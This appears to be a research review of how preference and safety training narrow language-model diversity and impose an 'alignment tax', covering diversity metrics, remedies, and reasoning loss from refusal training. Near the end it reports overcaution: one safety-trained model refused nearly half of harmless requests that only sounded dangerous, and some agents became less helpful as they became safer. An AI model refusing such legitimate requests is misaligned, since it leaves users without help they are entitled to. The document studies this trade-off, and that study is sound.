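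"Correct" also means something different on each task. IFEval checks only whether an answer obeys constraints such as a word limit, so correct answers can vary widely, and training could remove much of that variety. Correct solutions to an algebra problem must reach the same result, so they can differ only in method and wording.

No such split exists for stories or contested topics, because there is no answer key. Karouzos and colleagues' contradiction classifier gives a hint about contested topics. It compares pairs of answers and gives a score above 1 if they contradict each other more than they agree. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, the Think model 1.04 and the Instruct model 0.95. The Think model may still take different positions on the same question, even though its answers have become much closer in meaning overall, but the score can't distinguish this from mere inconsistency.

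### Narrower opinions

Broader studies suggest that the loss of diversity isn't limited to Olmo. Karouzos and colleagues cite two papers from 2025. *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues, found that aligned models across many families and sizes produce very similar outputs. *Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity*, by West and Potts, found that base models produce more varied outputs than aligned ones. Neither finding shows which training stage is responsible.

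In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran a controlled experiment on opinions. They trained models towards one side of a disagreement and examined what happened to the other side. Each question describes an everyday decision with two reasonable options, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. The questions cover six such value dimensions, and a separate copy of each model was trained towards each end of each dimension. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

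All three methods made the favoured side dominant when the prompt didn't ask for either side, which Dierking and colleagues call "default collapse". With SFT, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. The effect was about as strong on questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training. It also appeared when the models answered in their own words, although training used only multiple-choice questions.

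The models also became worse at arguing or choosing the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to, which made their one-sided default harder for users to override. Dierking and colleagues call this a loss of steerability. The loss grew with further training, and in the DPO and RLHF runs it was worse when the KL penalty was weaker. It appeared later in free-form answers than in multiple-choice ones.

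When steering failed, the models mostly weren't refusing. On the same questions, they often answered incorrectly when researchers asked which of two options expressed a given value. Training them only to recognise the values restored much of the lost steerability and left the default mostly unchanged, so the models had apparently not permanently lost the ability to express the other side.

Dierking and colleagues also tested a way to prevent the default collapse. The developer sets a target for how often each viewpoint appears, and training maximises reward while keeping the model close to that target. In their experiments, this raised reward on one dimension and moved the mix of viewpoints on another closer to the target.

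The experiment shows what one-sided training can do, but not how often it happens in practice. Every preference label favoured the same side, except where the researchers added disagreement. Real preference data mixes many topics and opinions. The researchers also set the labels according to their chosen target instead of using human votes. SFT had the same effect as the two preference methods, so a model can lose the alternatives without any preference training if all its examples favour the same side.

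### How much of the narrowing is due to preference training?

In Olmo's Instruct model, DPO accounts for 23 of the 66 points lost, or about a third. Its share falls to 25% if one counts only correct answers, using the summed embedding distances on the six checkable tasks, while SFT accounts for 61% and reinforcement learning for 14%. In the Think model, DPO's share of the total loss was only about 6%, and reinforcement learning then reversed it.

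These figures come from training on AI-generated preferences and mostly automatic checks, not human feedback. For human preferences, the best evidence is still Kirk and colleagues' experiment, where RLHF removed 69% to 87% of the embedding distance that remained between an OPT model's answers after SFT, depending on the model's size. Olmo's percentages are relative to the base model, so the two aren't directly comparable. Relative to SFT, DPO removed 37% of the distance in Olmo's Instruct model, roughly half as much as RLHF removed in OPT.

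The larger effect may have causes other than human preferences. Kirk and colleagues used PPO, tested only summaries, and started from an SFT model whose outputs were still varied. That model's training summaries came from Reddit, so presumably thousands of people had written them, and it was trained on each one only once. Olmo's Think model, by contrast, had learned from two AI teachers. Preference training can't remove variety that SFT has already removed, so a method that is destructive after broad SFT could look harmless after narrow SFT.

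For the same reason, a developer can't use these shares to predict how much variety would survive without preference training. On GSM8K, DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then removed 37. Without DPO, reinforcement learning would have had less variety to remove, and the model might have ended up about as diverse. The RL-Zero results suggest that skipping both SFT and DPO can avoid most of the narrowing, but most RL-Zero models are much less capable than the models they would have to replace.

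## When is reduced diversity a real loss, and can it be restored?

Losing variety is often an improvement, because wrong and incoherent answers count as variety too. The loss is real when someone needs several good answers, or relies on disagreement between answers to catch mistakes. It may also matter when many people write with the same model. Several methods restore some of the variety, usually with some loss of quality, but researchers have rarely tested them on models trained with human preferences.

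### Counting only the good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose a measure that ignores bad answers, which they call effective semantic diversity. The model writes $K$ answers to a prompt, and its score is

$$\frac{\text{number of different meanings among the acceptable answers}}{K}.$$

Suppose two models each write 32 answers and are scored on the number of different acceptable answers divided by 32. The first writes 8 acceptable answers, all different, and scores 25%. The second writes 24 acceptable answers with 12 different meanings among them, and scores 37.5% even though half of its acceptable answers are repeats. Someone looking for ideas would get more ideas from the second model.

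It is hard to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, so Shypula and colleagues first used programs. They prepared 108 tasks that describe a function's input but not what the function should do with it. A program is acceptable if it returns a result for every test input without an error, and two programs mean the same thing if they return the same results. They generated 32 programs per task with each model.

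Post-trained models scored higher than base models on this measure. Reinforcement learning also scored higher than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by about 2.5 standard deviations, even though it made the programs more alike in syntax by a similar amount. DPO's advantage over SFT was small enough that it could be due to chance. The models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than the SFT models because many more of their programs worked, although they repeated themselves more when only working programs were counted.

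For creative writing, the researchers used 100 story prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs. A pair's score is its dissimilarity multiplied by both stories' quality ratings. The table shows the average ratings, in percent, for models built on Llama 3.1 8B, with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
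|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Tulu 3, SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tulu 3, DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Tulu 3, DPO and RL | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| Meta's Instruct model | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

DPO halved the raw diversity of the stories, but quality rose so much that effective diversity hardly changed. This result depends on how heavily the score weights quality. The score multiplies two quality ratings, so a rise in both from 60% to 90% makes up for losing more than half of the raw diversity. A novelist who can repair a weak draft but wants a fresh idea might prefer the SFT model.

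Shypula and colleagues conclude that preference-tuned models beat both base and SFT models in creative writing, but their reported scores support only the comparison with base models. Across all model sizes and prompt formats, the preference-tuned Tulu models beat their base models in 19 of 21 comparisons and the SFT models in only 10 of 21.

Meta's own chat models scored below their base models in 10 of 12 comparisons. This is a concern because Meta trained them on human preferences, whereas the Tulu models learned mostly from AI-generated ones. But the quality ratings of Meta's chat models are suspiciously low for popular assistants, so the prompts may not have suited them.

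### Many attempts at one problem

Variety is most clearly useful when a program can check the answers, because then only one attempt has to succeed. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, its expected pass@k is the average over all problems of

$$1-(1-p_i)^k.$$

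On each attempt, a hypothetical base model has a 40% chance of solving any problem in one half of a test and a 2% chance in the other half. Training raises the 40% to 80% but lowers the 2% to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 40% of the problems on average and the base model solves 21%. The base model overtakes the trained model at five attempts. With 64 attempts, the base model solves 86% of the problems, while the trained model can never solve more than half.

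*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found this kind of crossover. Models trained with verifiable-reward RL did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them when $k$ was large. *The Invisible Leash* found a similar crossover against an SFT model. According to Liu (2026) in *The Alignment Tax*, it also found that RL made the models' next-token predictions less certain but their final answers less varied.

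A program supplied the reward in both cases, so neither result is evidence about human feedback. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter RLHF model gave the opposite result, still beating the original code model when both had up to 100 attempts at each programming problem.

There is still a good theoretical reason to expect the problem after preference training. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem that only coordinate geometry can solve, while 60% of the preferred solutions in training used classical methods. If a model started with no preference between the two methods and was trained to the optimum with a $\beta$ of 0.1, it would try coordinates only 1.7% of the time. Its chance of trying them at least once in ten attempts would be 16%, compared with more than 99% for a model that tried them 40% of the time.

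### Disagreement as a warning sign

One way to catch a model's mistakes is to ask the same question several times and distrust the answer if the replies disagree. A common version groups the replies by meaning and computes their semantic entropy,

$$-\sum_c q_c\log q_c,$$

where $q_c$ is the share of replies in group $c$. Ten replies that split seven to three have an entropy of 0.61. Ten replies that agree have an entropy of zero, whether they are right or wrong, so the method can't tell a fact from a firmly held error.

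In a preprint, Liu had Qwen3-14B, a post-trained model from Alibaba, answer each of 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times at a temperature of 1. When Liu grouped the answers by shared pairs of letters, all ten fell into one group for 40% of the questions. When Liu compared embeddings instead, the figure was 79%.

Both figures probably overstate the problem. Liu cut off every answer at 40 tokens, which left little room for them to differ. On 50 of the questions, the letter-pair method put all ten answers in one group 32% of the time at 40 tokens but only 8% of the time at 200. The results also depend heavily on the grouping method. On the first 200 questions, the letter-pair method put all the answers in one group for 28.5% of questions, while a stricter method, which joins two answers only if each implies the other, did so for 6% to 9%.

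Liu's checks on the embedding method are less reassuring than Liu suggests. When two embedding models were used to group another model's answers, all the answers to a question fell into a single group for 78% and 92% of questions, but the group counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.03). Liu treats the two high totals as independent confirmation. But if both methods were detecting the same thing, they should mostly agree on which questions had varied answers.

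The comparison with the base model is more convincing because the grouping method is the same for both. With the letter-pair method, the base model's answers formed a single group on 1% of those 200 questions, and the post-trained model's did on 28.5%. The average number of groups fell from 9.3 to 3.6. Qwen3's post-training had several stages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from preference training.

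Some of these single groups are harmless. Asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, a post-trained model correctly answered ten times that they pass through the body. Disagreement between answers matters if it still helps to find errors. Liu measured this by how often a wrong answer looks more uncertain than a right one, where 50% is no better than guessing. With the letter-pair groups, semantic entropy scored 54.8% over all 790 questions. On questions with a single group it scores exactly 50%, because every answer looks equally certain.

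But semantic entropy reached only 57.2% even where the answers varied. It would probably have been a poor error detector on this test even without the collapse in diversity, perhaps because TruthfulQA covers many popular misconceptions that a model may repeat consistently. A better experiment would check whether disagreement among the base model's answers predicts that model's errors more accurately.

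Uncertainty in the next-token probabilities within a single answer did slightly better than semantic entropy, at 59.9%, and requires no extra samples. It scored higher on school mathematics (GSM8K), at 72.4%. When Qwen3-14B answered only the half of the GSM8K problems on which it was most certain by this measure, its accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.2%. Selecting problems by answer length instead raised accuracy to 96.0%, but length was of little use on TruthfulQA.

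### Many people, one assistant

A model that repeats itself can also make its users' work more alike. Padmakumar and He (2023) tested this in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* by comparing essays that people wrote with help from a base model or an RLHF model. Shypula and colleagues report that the essays written with the RLHF model were less diverse on embedding-based measures.

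No single writer would notice this loss, so individual users have little reason to choose a more varied assistant, even if it would benefit readers as a whole. The experiment compares a base model with a finished one, so SFT may account for part of the difference.

Signs of the same effect appear outside experiments. Slocum and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kobak and colleagues, which found that words common in ChatGPT's writing became far more frequent in academic papers after its release. This shows that many researchers use ChatGPT and keep the words it tends to use, but not that their ideas have become more alike.

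### Raising the temperature

The simplest remedy is to sample at a higher temperature, which requires no training. Slocum and colleagues tried this with a DPO-trained model, which wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. At the normal temperature, both of their example stories were about a Dr. Amelia caring for her father. At a temperature of 1.4, the doctors and relatives varied more, but one story broke down into fragments of words and computer code.

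Raising the temperature harms long texts most because each additional token is another chance for an error. If it gave each token a 1% chance of being nonsense, a 60-token story would still have a 55% chance of containing no nonsense tokens, while a 500-token story would have less than a 1% chance.

Raising the temperature doesn't always restore much variety, either. Liu ran a small test with 50 TruthfulQA questions and five answers to each. All five answers fell into one group for 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, and still did for 38% at 1.5.

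### Training on rare good answers

Lanchantin and colleagues change which answers the model learns to prefer. Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. Their method, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. A threshold $\rho$ defines the good and bad answers. With $\rho$ at 30%, answers within the top 30% of the range of scores are good and those within the bottom 30% are bad.
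3. The preferred answer is the rarest of the good ones, and the rejected answer is the most common of the bad ones.
4. The model trains on these pairs with the usual DPO loss.

When $\rho$ is zero, this is the same as ordinary DPO. Developers can define "rare" as they like. In the main experiments it meant either that the model gave the answer a low probability or that the answer contained uncommon words.

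The team first asked models to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Existing models' answers varied little. GPT-4o's figures imply that it produced only about 255 different first names and 38 different occupations across 10,000 requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the name Astrid to more than a tenth of the people it invented.

The researchers ran DPO and DivPO on that Llama model, using answers it generated during training. The number of different names, cities and occupations averaged 8.5% of the number of valid answers after DPO and 54.1% after DivPO, a more than sixfold increase. The paper's abstract gives this as 45.6% more diversity, which is actually the difference in percentage points. Average quality, as scored by the public reward model ArmoRM, was slightly higher with DivPO (0.141 against 0.139). The training reward only checked whether the answer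 had the right format, so no human preferences were involved.

DPO left much more variety, at 20.4%, when the model generated all of its training answers in advance. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that when a model trains on answers it generates during training, narrower outputs can become narrower training data, which narrows the outputs further.

In a second task, the models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title, with ArmoRM as the reward model. With $\rho$ at 30%, DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more different words than DPO's, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", sixteen DPO lists contained 31 different words in total, and "witness" appeared in eleven lists. DivPO's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average score. Some of those words, such as "amulet" and "ennui", have little obvious connection with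 the title, so the reward model may score irrelevant words too highly.

The gain was much smaller in full stories. The original Llama model wrote a paragraph from each list of words, and the researchers counted the different words in sixteen stories per title:

| Source of the five words | Different words in 16 stories | ArmoRM quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 766 | 0.1609 |
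| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, $\rho=10\%$ | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, $\rho=30\%$ | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, $\rho=50\%$ | 921 | 0.1528 |

At 30%, DivPO's stories contained 15% more distinct words than DPO's and scored 2.3% lower on quality. At 50%, they contained 30% more distinct words and scored 6.7% lower. The gain in diversity presumably shrank in the stories because the same unmodified model wrote all of them, repeating its usual patterns. Training a model with DivPO on whole stories would better test whether it can vary plots as well as vocabulary.

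### Splitting the KL penalty

The KL penalty rewards variety and closeness to the reference model with a single weight, $\beta$. Slocum and colleagues give each its own weight in a method called Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big].$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the model spread its probability over more answers, while $\beta$ still controls the pull towards the reference model. With $\alpha=\beta$, this is the ordinary objective. If a share $p$ of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, the optimal odds are

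$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

If one of two answers that start out equally likely is preferred 60% of the time, and $\beta=0.1$, the preferred answer ends up with a probability of 98.3% when $\alpha$ is 0.1. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 lowers that probability to 88%, and raising it to 1 lowers it to 60%, which matches the preferences.

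SPL also reduces preference collapse, in which the reference model's probabilities outweigh people's preferences. If the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 10%, SPL with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ raises it to 55%, while the ordinary objective at $\beta=1$ raises it to only 14%.

However, the reference model also keeps the output coherent, and a high $\alpha$ weakens this protection. When $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, gibberish that is a trillionth as likely as a normal sentence under the reference model becomes a millionth as likely, before accounting for any difference in reward. There is far more possible gibberish than good text, so these small probabilities can add up.

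SPL's optimum is the same as the ordinary optimum with a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$ applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. The most likely answer therefore stays the most likely, which an ordinary temperature doesn't guarantee. Slocum and colleagues used SPL to train Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's human-preference data, which tests human feedback more directly than the DivPO experiments do. With $\alpha$ at twice $\beta$, the doctor stories varied about as much as DPO's did at a temperature of 1.4, but contained far fewer non-words. On chat prompts too, the same increase in diversity lowered quality less with SPL than with a higher temperature.

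They also report better calibration on multiple-choice questions and higher accuracy on difficult mathematics problems when the model could make several attempts. SPL worked best with $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1. Quality fell at higher values, which they suggest was partly due to rater errors.

### Asking for several answers at once

Users can't retrain a model, but they can change their prompt. *Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang and colleagues, proposes asking for several answers in one reply, with a probability for each. This may work because the most typical reply to "tell me a joke" is one famous joke, while the most typical reply to a request for five jokes contains five different ones. Liu reports that Zhang and colleagues found that DPO reduced diversity from 20.8% to 10.8% on their measure, and that their prompt recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

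The method makes every reply longer, and the less likely answers may be weaker than the model's usual one. The probabilities the model states can also be unreliable, but this hardly matters for brainstorming, because the user needs only the list.

### A different training recipe

Some preference training may not need a remedy. Liu compared two families of open models on 200 TruthfulQA questions, again with answers capped at 40 tokens. In Zephyr, ten answers formed 8.6 groups on average after SFT and 8.0 after DPO. In Tulu 3, they formed 9.0 groups after SFT and 9.3 after DPO and verifiable-reward RL. Both families used DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1, so the strength of the KL penalty doesn't explain the difference. The preference data might, since Zephyr used one dataset and Tulu 3 used a mixture covering many subjects. But the base models also differed, and only Tulu 3 had the RL stage.

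Liu's March 2026 paper suggests running the same test on models trained with DivPO and similar methods. That would show whether these methods restore useful disagreement on factual questions or only add variety to stories and names.

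## Do these costs make human-feedback models less competitive?

Most people who want an assistant strongly prefer a human-feedback model to a raw base model, so the costs haven't made human-feedback models uncompetitive with base models. Base models are still better at a few specialised jobs. The costs matter more in competition with models trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. The best recent methods for teaching refusal lower reasoning scores only slightly, but they can make a model refuse many more legitimate requests.

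### The adoption argument

Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption", because if a training method makes a model safer but worse at its job, developers have a reason to deploy the unaligned version. They were thinking mainly of future, highly capable systems, and considered InstructGPT good news because replay had removed most of its benchmark losses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes the same argument about safety techniques in general, and counts difficulty of implementation as part of the tax.

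For a lower benchmark score to make a human-feedback model less competitive, customers have to care more about what got worse than about what improved, and the developer needs an unaligned model that does better overall. That alternative could be the raw base model, a model trained only to be helpful, or one trained mainly on verifiable rewards, and the evidence differs a great deal among the three.

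### Competing with the raw base model

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that GPT-3. On these prompts, training on human feedback helped users more than making the model over a hundred times larger. Leike measures the alignment tax as the extra computation an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one, so the tax here would be strongly negative.

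Human-feedback training took less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining, so Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, at least for the requests their customers sent.

It is less clear how this kind of cost grows with model size. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters until they met a fixed standard of behaviour. The computing needed to correct risky attitudes grew as $N^{0.48}$, where $N$ is the model's size, so a model ten times as large needed about three times as much. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the exponent was 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the computing needed grows more slowly than model size. The study was a pilot by a single researcher and used light fine-tuning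 instead of RLHF.

The benchmark losses mattered little to OpenAI's customers because few of them used the model for similar tasks. About 57% of their prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% asked for classification or question answering. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of benchmark-style tasks. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

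OpenAI checked whether the preference figures depended on the choice of labellers or prompts. InstructGPT might have learned the tastes of the labellers who trained it, so a separate group who had supplied no training data also judged its outputs, and they preferred it about as often. The prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT because customers had written them for earlier versions of it, but results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

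Even so, people's preference for a model on assistant prompts doesn't show that it performs better on every task. For a company that only translated French, GPT-3 would still have been slightly better than the human-feedback model trained with replay. Bai and colleagues' conclusion that there was "little reason" to deploy a model without alignment training is fair for assistants but too strong for some other products.

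### Jobs that suit a base model

A base model is the better choice when a task requires unpredictability. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had versions of Llama 3.1 play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

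| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu 3, SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu 3, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Meta's Instruct model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Preference training causes only part of the loss of randomness. In hide-and-seek, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by 45 points, and preference training with DPO lowered it by another 36. The loss matters little commercially, because a developer can get random numbers from one line of code. It could matter more for an AI agent that bargains on someone's behalf, since an opponent can exploit a predictable negotiator.

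West and Potts also ran a small poetry contest, in which human judges found the base models' poems the most original. Alignment seemed to make the poems more pleasant but less original. Base models often write badly, though. When Shypula and colleagues measured variety only among good stories, preference-tuned models usually beat their base models. A base model therefore suits a fiction writer who is willing to throw away most of its drafts.

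Base models may also be better at imitating people. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on more than 10,000 human decisions in games such as bargaining and negotiation. In multi-round games, the base models beat the aligned models by nearly 10 to 1 at predicting what people did. The aligned models did better on one-shot textbook games, on lottery choices and in the first round of the multi-round games.

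Shapira and colleagues explain that alignment makes a model predict that people will behave as theory prescribes. These predictions hold until players start to retaliate or return favours. The result doesn't establish that base models make better simulated survey respondents, because survey respondents have no earlier rounds to react to. Aligned models raise a separate concern in surveys, because one-sided training can make a single opinion dominate their answers.

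Base models' other advantages are weaker reasons to use them. Their probabilities are often better calibrated, but adjusting the finished model's temperature can fix much of the difference on multiple-choice questions. They sometimes solve more problems when given hundreds of attempts, which is useful only to someone who can run that many attempts and check the answers. Their varied output could also help in generating synthetic training data, but the Olmo 3 team used reasoning written by other AI models that already reasoned well, presumably because most of a base model's attempts would have been wrong.

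Anyone who wants a base model can usually find an open one. Shapira and colleagues relied on open base models to assemble their 120 pairs. The Allen Institute for AI published the base version of Olmo 3, and Canale used base versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3 with up to 14 billion parameters, although Alibaba did not release one for the 32-billion-parameter model. But free base models are poor evidence of demand, because a developer has to make the base model anyway to build an assistant, and publishing it costs very little. These studies show that researchers use base models, but not that customers would pay for them.

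### What preference ratings can hide

We can't use the comparison with GPT-3 to measure how much performance a model loses when it is trained to refuse harmful requests. Training for helpfulness makes a model's existing skills easier to use, and this gain can hide any loss from the refusal training.

InstructGPT had little training of the second kind. Its labellers put helpfulness first during training, even when a request might be harmful, and the finished model usually complied. When Ouyang and colleagues explicitly asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The 85% preference rate is therefore mostly evidence about helpfulness training.

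A better comparison is with a model trained on human preferences for helpfulness alone. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they could train models with and without the harmlessness data. The two goals conflicted, and a reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. One would expect this if the most helpful answer to a harmful request is also the most harmful. Reward models trained on both kinds learned both, and larger ones did so better.

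Crowdworkers found the helpful-only assistant far easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They rated the assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless as very helpful and much less harmful. This suggests that training a chatbot to be harmless need not make it unhelpful, but these ratings came from conversations and don't measure how well the models reason.

### Reasoning lost to safety training

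In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how adding safety training to a reasoning model affects its reasoning. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They tried two datasets. DirectRefusal puts a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning about the request. Both runs used supervised fine-tuning, without human preferences or reinforcement learning.

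| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

(AIME and MATH500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA contains science questions at PhD level.)

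Safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight graphics processors, but it noticeably weakened the model's reasoning. Training with SafeChain halved the share of harmful answers and lowered the average reasoning score by 7 points. Training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then reasoned worse than it had before its reasoning training.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. When they fine-tuned LIMO32B, another reasoning model, on SafeChain, it lost 8 points on GPQA and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model became no safer, so its loss of reasoning ability can't simply be a trade-off for safety. It looks more like the forgetting that SFT on unfamiliar text often causes.

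Another problem with DirectRefusal is that its thousand examples contain almost no reasoning, so a model trained on them could easily learn to reason less about mathematics too. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek combined helpfulness and harmlessness training for its reasoning model, R1, with further work on reasoning, which their own simplified procedure leaves out.

### Cheaper ways to teach refusal

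If unfamiliar text causes the loss, safety data in the model's own words should do less damage. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the smaller s1.1-7B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They asked the model to rewrite the reasoning and refusals in the safety data, removed rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Before any safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful requests.

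| Safety data | Reasoning: original text | Reasoning: rewritten text | Safe answers: original text | Safe answers: rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting removed about three-quarters of the loss with DirectRefusal but only a fifth with STAR-1, and the model still lost 9 to 16 points. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that models forget less when they train on their own answers. But rewriting probably also replaced DirectRefusal's fixed reasoning with more varied reasoning, so the model's familiarity with the text may not explain the whole improvement.

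Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data but changed the training method. They used LoRA in its most restrictive form, where the change to each weight matrix is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. They reasoned that refusing is a simple behaviour that a small change can produce, while full fine-tuning also disturbs weights the model needs for reasoning.

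Xue and Mirzasoleiman used models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All three became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and reasoned nearly as well as before, with slight drops on a few tests. They did not test the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal. The method also didn't work well on an ordinary instruction-following model, so it may not help developers of simpler chatbots.

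Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning and trained on reasoning problems at the same time. Let $g_s$ be the gradient that improves safety and $g_r$ the one that improves reasoning. If they point in conflicting directions, the method removes the part of $g_s$ that would harm reasoning:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

For example, if $g_s=(3,-1)$ and $g_r=(0,2)$, the corrected safety gradient is $(3,0)$. This protects reasoning exactly only when the training steps are extremely small.

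A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 73.4 on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge before this training and 73.8 afterwards. Its share of safe answers on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, rose from 77% to 100%. One extra AIME problem is enough to explain the 0.4-point gain, but the model evidently lost almost nothing on the five tests. Even plain PPO with a single safety score reduced the average only to 72.2. A 7-billion-parameter model's average fell slightly with SAVeR², from 65.5 to 64.8, although one of its programming scores fell by 6 points.

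The extra training on reasoning problems may hide part of the loss from safety training. A fairer baseline would be the same model with the same reasoning training but no safety training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, leaving out the reasoning problems lowered the MATH500 score from 93.1 to 90.6, and leaving out the gradient correction had the same effect. Still, developers are unlikely to skip safety training because of a loss that some additional reasoning training can offset.

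### The cost in refused requests

The most obvious drawback of restraint is that a model may refuse harmless requests. Mathematics tests can't detect this, because nobody expects a model to refuse an algebra problem. Sun and colleagues also tested harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of them. After SAVeR² it refused 47.7%, and after additional training on harmless examples it still refused 22.3%.

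The safety scores reported with that model's benchmark results match those of the version that refused 47.7% of the harmless requests, so the benchmark results probably come from that version. A model can apparently keep its reasoning scores while refusing nearly half of them. The requests were chosen to be confusing, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, but customers in medicine or computer security might see many.

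AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, show a similar conflict. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that whatever made the agents safer also made them less helpful, with differences in one accounting for 77% of the variation in the other. Optimising for both at once only moved the agents to a different point along this trade-off. Simple strategies, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options without acting, could do well on both, but training with DPO didn't reliably produce them.

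OpenAI has had more success by changing what it rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training a model to be as helpful as it safely can, instead of either complying or refusing. In a controlled experiment, the new approach was as safe as refusal training, and reviewers who weighed safety and helpfulness together much preferred it. OpenAI's newer gpt5-r was also safer and more helpful than o3, although the two models differ in many other ways.

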